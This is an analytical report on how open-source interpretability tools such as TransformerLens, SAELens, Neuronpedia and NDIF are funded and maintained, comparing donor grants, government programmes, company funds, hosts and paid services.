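Bergal and colleagues describe how this problem affected the assessment of a grant to the AI safety company Conjecture for a workshop in Japan. Caleb Parikh, who assessed it, pointed out that an organisation has a reason to seek donations for its most appealing project and spend its own money on something less useful. Partly for that reason, he valued the grant at about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been worth, though he didn't consider that number reliable. Decode was much smaller than a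 typical company and had less money to spare, so the discount for its dashboards should probably be smaller.

The donors most likely paid for public access that Google would have left incomplete, so their money probably didn't replace Google's own spending. Google still benefited, and so did outside researchers, who could now look up features without running the model themselves.

Gemma Scope 2 is a more worrying case. Decode had made dashboards before, so by December 2025 Google could reasonably expect it to make them for the new weights too. That gave Google less reason to budget for the work. Decode was still uploading the new dashboards in January 2026, and there is no public sign that Google paid for them. If donors always cover this work, Google will never have to decide whether to do it, and it will become harder to tell whether Google would have done it without them.

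A message from Nanda or Decode asking Google for the money would help settle the question. If Google refused before anyone approached donors, the donors almost certainly made a difference. If nobody asked Google because charitable money was easier to get, the donors may well have covered a cost that Google would have paid. Decode's records of who eventually paid and of its monthly dashboard output before and after the grant would show whether the money sped up the work.

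### What rejected applications could show

The best way to find out what happens without a grant is to look at people who were refused one. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications and accepted 159. It rejected the other 666, 153 of them without a full review. The fund's report doesn't list the unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders can't check whether any of them wanted to build interpretability tools or built them without the grant.

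The fund could make a fairly good comparison from its own records. Managers score applications, and projects just above the cut-off should be similar to those just below it. The more of the tools just below the cut-off that were built anyway, the less difference the grants probably made. But there may be only a handful of tools near the cut-off, so a single determined volunteer could change the result.

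When money became scarce at the end of 2022, the fund raised its standard so much that it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, assuming its scores were consistent. It therefore funded some projects in early 2022 that were very similar to ones it refused in 2023. Following both groups would be another way to show what donors added, and the fund already knows who they are.

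The periods between grants are the closest thing so far to a test of how these tools would fare without philanthropy. Neuronpedia stayed online in February 2024 because Lin could afford to pay for it. At TransformerLens, volunteers' code went unreviewed for a long time before Meyer arrived. Both tools survived, but these gaps were short or ended when someone stepped in, so they can't show what would have happened over a few years without donors.

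## How could upkeep be paid for in the long run?

The code libraries are cheap to maintain, but services that run models for people cost much more. At the rate of Bryce Meyer's 2023 stipend, one full-time engineer each for TransformerLens and SAELens would cost about $200,000 a year. NSF's award to Northeastern averages $2.25 million a year, not including NDIF's processors. Neuronpedia is in between. Johnny Lin wanted at least $250,000 a year for it in 2024, when the site ran only a tiny model.

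Five arrangements could cover these costs, and they differ a lot in who can stop paying.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who can end it | Does it pay for maintenance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable charitable grants | Donors | The donor, at each renewal | Only if the donor chooses to |
| Government facility | Taxpayers | The agency, or the politicians who set its budget | Yes, while the award lasts |
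| Fund shared by companies | The member companies | Members who leave, or the committee that picks projects | Yes, though mostly for security so far |
| University or foundation host | Usually outside donors, sometimes the host | The host or its donors | Yes, if the host can raise the money |
| Paid services | Customers | The owner, or customers who stop buying | Yes, for the parts customers use |

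### Grants that donors can renew

The best precedent for charitable grants comes from biology. In 2019, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, launched a grant programme for open source software. Its *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software* reviews 193 grants from the programme, worth $51.8 million in total and about $268,000 each on average. A grant of that average size would pay a TransformerLens maintainer for almost four and a half years at the $60,000 a year Meyer asked for in 2025.

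The programme explicitly paid for maintenance as well as growth. Maintainers of mature projects generally felt able to handle the technical work but wanted help with project management, finding contributors and keeping their projects going. Nearly half of the funded proposals led to work with other open-source projects. One grantee, Robert Haase, said in the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *How open source software is transforming biomedicine* that his project no longer relied on single individuals or groups.

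Most of this evidence comes from the funder and people it paid. The summary also shows that yearly mentions of ImageJ/Fiji, a funded image-analysis tool, grew from just under 10,000 in 2013 to nearly 100,000 in 2022. The grants can't explain most of that growth, because the grant programme didn't exist for six of those nine years.

TransformerLens would struggle in a contest like this. The programme chose software that biomedical researchers already relied on. Its first round supported six projects hosted by the scientific software nonprofit NumFOCUS, including pandas and NumPy, which people use throughout science. Only a few hundred public projects use TransformerLens, so it needs a donor who cares about interpretability in particular.

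Open Philanthropy supplied most of the donor money that might have helped these tools, so a lot of damage could follow if that one foundation changed its mind. Interpretability donors could share this risk by funding grants jointly. Chan Zuckerberg later did this, inviting applications for its sixth funding round with the Wellcome Trust and the Kavli Foundation, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

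Grants of this size are less suited to paying for servers. At the earlier estimate of $560,000 a year for NDIF's processors, $268,000 would last less than six months.

### Governments as hosts and as customers

NDIF is already a government-funded facility, but its NSF award ends in April 2028. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, instead uses public procurement law, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). This lets the government buy software maintenance much as it would buy road repairs. It can order security fixes or better testing without presenting them as new research.

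The fund began as a pilot in October 2022. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, gives its budget as €11.5 million in 2023 and €17 million in 2024, when the government set up a permanent agency to run it. By then it had invested about €23.5 million in over 60 technologies, an average of just under €400,000 each. Shiah counted nearly 500 applications to the fund, for more than €114 million of work, in *Celebrating two years of empowering public digital infrastructure*.

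The Sovereign Tech Agency also has a fellowship for people who maintain software, and in March 2026 it invited community managers and technical writers to apply. This would suit a library like TransformerLens, where answering questions and reviewing volunteers' code take a lot of time.

But the German fund supports basic components that most digital systems need, and interpretability libraries aren't among them. A proposed European version, with at least €350 million over seven years, would have a similar focus. The German fund's contract model is still worth copying. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute could pay someone to maintain the tools its own researchers use, without a large new programme.

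In the United States, NSF has a programme for turning research software into projects that can last. It made its first awards in 2022, nearly $8 million for more than 20 projects, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NSF invests nearly $8 million in inaugural cohort of open-source projects*. The current version is NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, which has an expected budget of $40 million and three kinds of award:

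- up to $300,000 for a year of planning, which can't go towards developing the product
- up to $1.5 million over two years to build an organisation around the software, including its continuing development
- up to $1.5 million over two years to make existing software safer

Northeastern appears to meet the basic requirements to apply on behalf of nnsight. The second kind of award would provide up to $750,000 a year, a third of the present award's yearly average. As of 6 October 2026, NSF listed the programme as open, with the next deadline on 2 March 2027, so Northeastern could apply more than a year before its current funding ends.

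Jonah Larson couldn't apply for NSF funding for TransformerLens on his own, because NSF accepts proposals only from organisations, which must be based in the United States. Applicants need letters from three to five outside users or contributors, which TransformerLens could easily get, and a plan for covering costs after the award ends. If the software will depend on someone else's machines, NSF wants a letter stating how much computing the owner will provide and for how long. NDIF would need such a letter from Illinois.

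Large sums for research computing don't necessarily help pay for upkeep. In July 2026, NSF (2026) announced $83 million for systems that store and connect scientific data. That money may make NAIRR more useful, but it isn't for keeping a 405-billion-parameter model loaded.

### What companies did after Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the traffic on the web. Volunteers maintained OpenSSL, and many of the world's richest companies depended on it. The Linux Foundation responded with a shared fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The founders included Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*.

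The Linux Foundation asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years and offered it a seat on the committee that chose projects, according to eWeek. By the end of May, the Linux Foundation (2014) had announced five more backers and an audit of OpenSSL. OpenSSL also got enough money for two full-time developers, according to domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014). In 2015, the companies' commitments came to about $5.5 million over three years, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts*.

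So a fairly small fund paid for actual maintainers, and it did so quickly. It also took a crisis to create it.

The Linux Foundation's later security programmes, the Open Source Security Foundation and Alpha-Omega, took over this work. According to AWS, one of its funders, Alpha-Omega has paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. It wants its grants to lead organisations to budget for security themselves. Alpha-Omega (2024) reported that the Rust and Eclipse foundations had added security to their annual budgets. But in September 2026 it was still helping the Rust Foundation support a dedicated engineer.

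AI companies already pay into this system. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. One percent of that, $125,000, would pay a TransformerLens maintainer for 15 months at $100,000 a year. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $100,000 a year to interpretability tools, on the 2014 terms, the total could fund an engineer for each of the two libraries and leave $100,000 a year unspent.

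They have weaker reasons to do so, though. Heartbleed put the companies' customers at risk, whereas a broken TransformerLens mostly hurts students and academics. Anthropic and Google also have internal tools and engineers to fix them. A fund might appeal to them more as a cheap way to get outside research on their methods and models.

Outsiders use these tools partly to check companies' claims, so it would be awkward if the companies alone decided which tools to fund. With several members, no single company would control the choice, and giving academics some of the committee seats would also help. The 2014 fund mainly paid people, so NDIF would still need processors under a similar fund.

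### Finding a host

A host institution, such as a university or foundation, can keep a project running when its maintainer leaves. When Meyer stepped back from TransformerLens, a host could have advertised the job, held the money for it and kept the passwords.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative points out in its summary of the programme that students and fellows who lead university software projects graduate or move on. NDIF is less exposed to this turnover because it employs software engineers and a manager, but those jobs depend on continued funding.

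A project still needs money for upkeep after it finds a host. NumFOCUS already hosted pandas, NumPy and Matplotlib when it welcomed Chan Zuckerberg's grants, and it praised the donor for being willing to fund maintenance. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of free programs, started a $10 million AI initiative in April 2026 with a first donation of $1.75 million, which left $8.25 million to raise.

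A small tool probably shouldn't have its own foundation. TransformerLens and SAELens could instead share one host and perhaps one paid engineer who knows both. Decode already runs SAELens and has a fiscal sponsor, so it could be the host, but its team is very small and it would need a larger and steadier income to take on TransformerLens as well.

### Charging some users

Paid services make the most sense for processors, because each customer uses up something that costs money. But a provider has to cover the idle hours too. If a server costs c dollars an hour and customers pay for a fraction u of its time, the lowest price that covers the cost is

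c / u

for each hour of use. Suppose a server with eight processors costs $24 an hour and customers use it a quarter of the time. They would have to pay $96 for each hour they use, before any salaries.

That could still be cheaper than renting a server. Someone who needs four minutes of computing during a four-hour session would pay $6.40, while renting the whole server for the session would cost $96. But someone whose job keeps the server busy for all four hours would pay $384 for the shared service, so renting would be cheaper. A paid version of NDIF would therefore attract people with short experiments, and free users could use some of the idle time.

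It's unclear whether enough customers exist. Academics have small budgets, and large companies can examine their models with their own tools. Companies that use open-weight models but have no interpretability team seem the most likely buyers. Lin mentioned "future platforms" from Decode when announcing interp-engine but didn't explain them, so Decode may be considering other products.

Charging also changes which work gets done. A customer might pay to add support for a new Qwen model but not to keep a three-year-old GPT-2 experiment working, even if another researcher needs that experiment to check a published result.

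### What Nvidia promised about Hugging Face

Hugging Face shows that a company with enough users can support a lot of free infrastructure by selling services such as computing. The interpretability tools depend on it for model files, Gemma Scope's weights and the Transformers library, most of which people can download for free.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year and the price at about 86 times that. The revenue comes to about $8 a year for each of its more than 18 million users. No interpretability tool has nearly that many users to share its costs.

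Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and that people could choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. They wouldn't have to use Nvidia's processors to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he would keep running it as a neutral platform within Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia pays $16.4b for Hugging Face*.

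In that statement, Huang did not promise that hosting would remain free or say how long any of the commitments would last. Nvidia could also favour itself without breaking them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that Nvidia could arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips.

Two things have since made the promises less certain. The US Justice Department has asked how the deal would affect competition, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Then Huang resigned in November. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI "harder than ever", according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so its new leadership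 hasn't had to run the platform yet.

Models can disappear from Hugging Face even if the site stays open. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* mentions a modified version of GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed for breaking its content policy, with no sign that Nvidia was involved. Interpretability researchers often study modified models, so removals like this could affect them whoever owns the site. Some bloggers have told people to download their favourite models before Hugging Face shuts down, but a shutdown seems unlikely, since open models help Nvidia sell chips.

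Keeping a backup would be cheap. Gemma Scope 2 has over a trillion parameters, which take up about 4,000 GB at four bytes each. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $80 a month. But at an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, 100 complete public downloads would cost the host $20,000. A university could sensibly keep a copy for emergencies, but would have a hard time replacing Hugging Face as the public host.

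### Are three similar tools too many?

TransformerBridge, nnsight and interp-engine all let researchers read and change activations. When a new kind of model comes out, somebody has to find its parts and give them standard names, and much of this work is done several times. TransformerBridge and interp-engine both need it, and users of circuit-tracer's nnsight version have to write a simple mapping for each new model.

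The tools are less interchangeable. Only nnsight is built to work with NDIF, interp-engine suits sites with many users, and TransformerBridge keeps years of older projects and teaching material usable. If Larson stopped working, many researchers could move to nnsight, but they would have to rewrite their code and some would lose features.

Maintaining a spare library purely as insurance would be expensive. One maintainer at $100,000 a year would cost as much in two years as the middle estimate for rewriting TransformerLens from scratch. Paying for overlapping tools is worthwhile only because each is useful even when it isn't needed as a backup.

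It also protects against fewer problems than it seems to. Suppose each of three tools has a 20% chance of failing over some period. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now add a 5% chance of something that breaks all of them together, such as losing access to model files. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

These numbers are invented, but the tools do share a risk. TransformerBridge and nnsight both work with Hugging Face's versions of models. Interp-engine normally runs on vLLM, which makes it somewhat more independent of Hugging Face, but it still needs the model weights.

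The best argument for overlapping tools is that researchers can find errors by comparing them. While testing interp-engine, Lin's team found errors in other tools and helped fix them, and it plans to repeat the comparisons periodically. A team with only one tool would have had nothing to compare it with, and could have published wrong numbers without noticing.

It would be sensible for the projects to keep their separate tools but share their tests and their maps of where each model's parts are. Lin's team has already published its test scripts. A funder could make shared tests a condition of its grants and wouldn't need to force the projects to merge.

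### Does AI make maintenance cheaper?

AI tools have made it cheaper to write the code. Larson wants his Claude tool to draft an adapter from just an architecture's Hugging Face name, and hopes it might eventually automate the whole job. Lin's team wrote interp-engine with AI help, and its chatbot answers questions about the documentation, so some users may no longer need to ask a person.

The work of checking adapters will take longer to eliminate than the work of writing them. Suppose an adapter takes six hours to write and four to review, and Claude cuts the writing to one hour, so the total falls from ten hours to five. If contributors then submit twice as many adapters, they still spend only two hours writing instead of six, but Larson, the maintainer, spends eight hours reviewing instead of four.

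Open-source security teams already have trouble with upkeep. Maintainers now have to sort through large numbers of security reports written by AI. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux developer, as warning that "grant funding alone" won't solve this problem.

Automatic tests help only if they check the right thing. TransformerBridge's tests compare its outputs with Hugging Face's, but the bridge runs the same model, so a misplaced hook could give researchers the wrong activations without changing the output. To catch this, a test has to compare the activations themselves, or change one and check that it has the expected effect. Someone who understands the architecture still has to decide what the correct result is, at least for the first tool that supports that architecture.

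Projects still have to pay for servers, even with AI assistance. Interp-engine reduces the computing needed for each experiment, and Lin's team provides a calculator that finds the smallest suitable processor for a given model. But Lin expects people to use the engine through AI agents as well. Agents can run experiments all night, so free services may need stricter usage limits even as each experiment gets cheaper.
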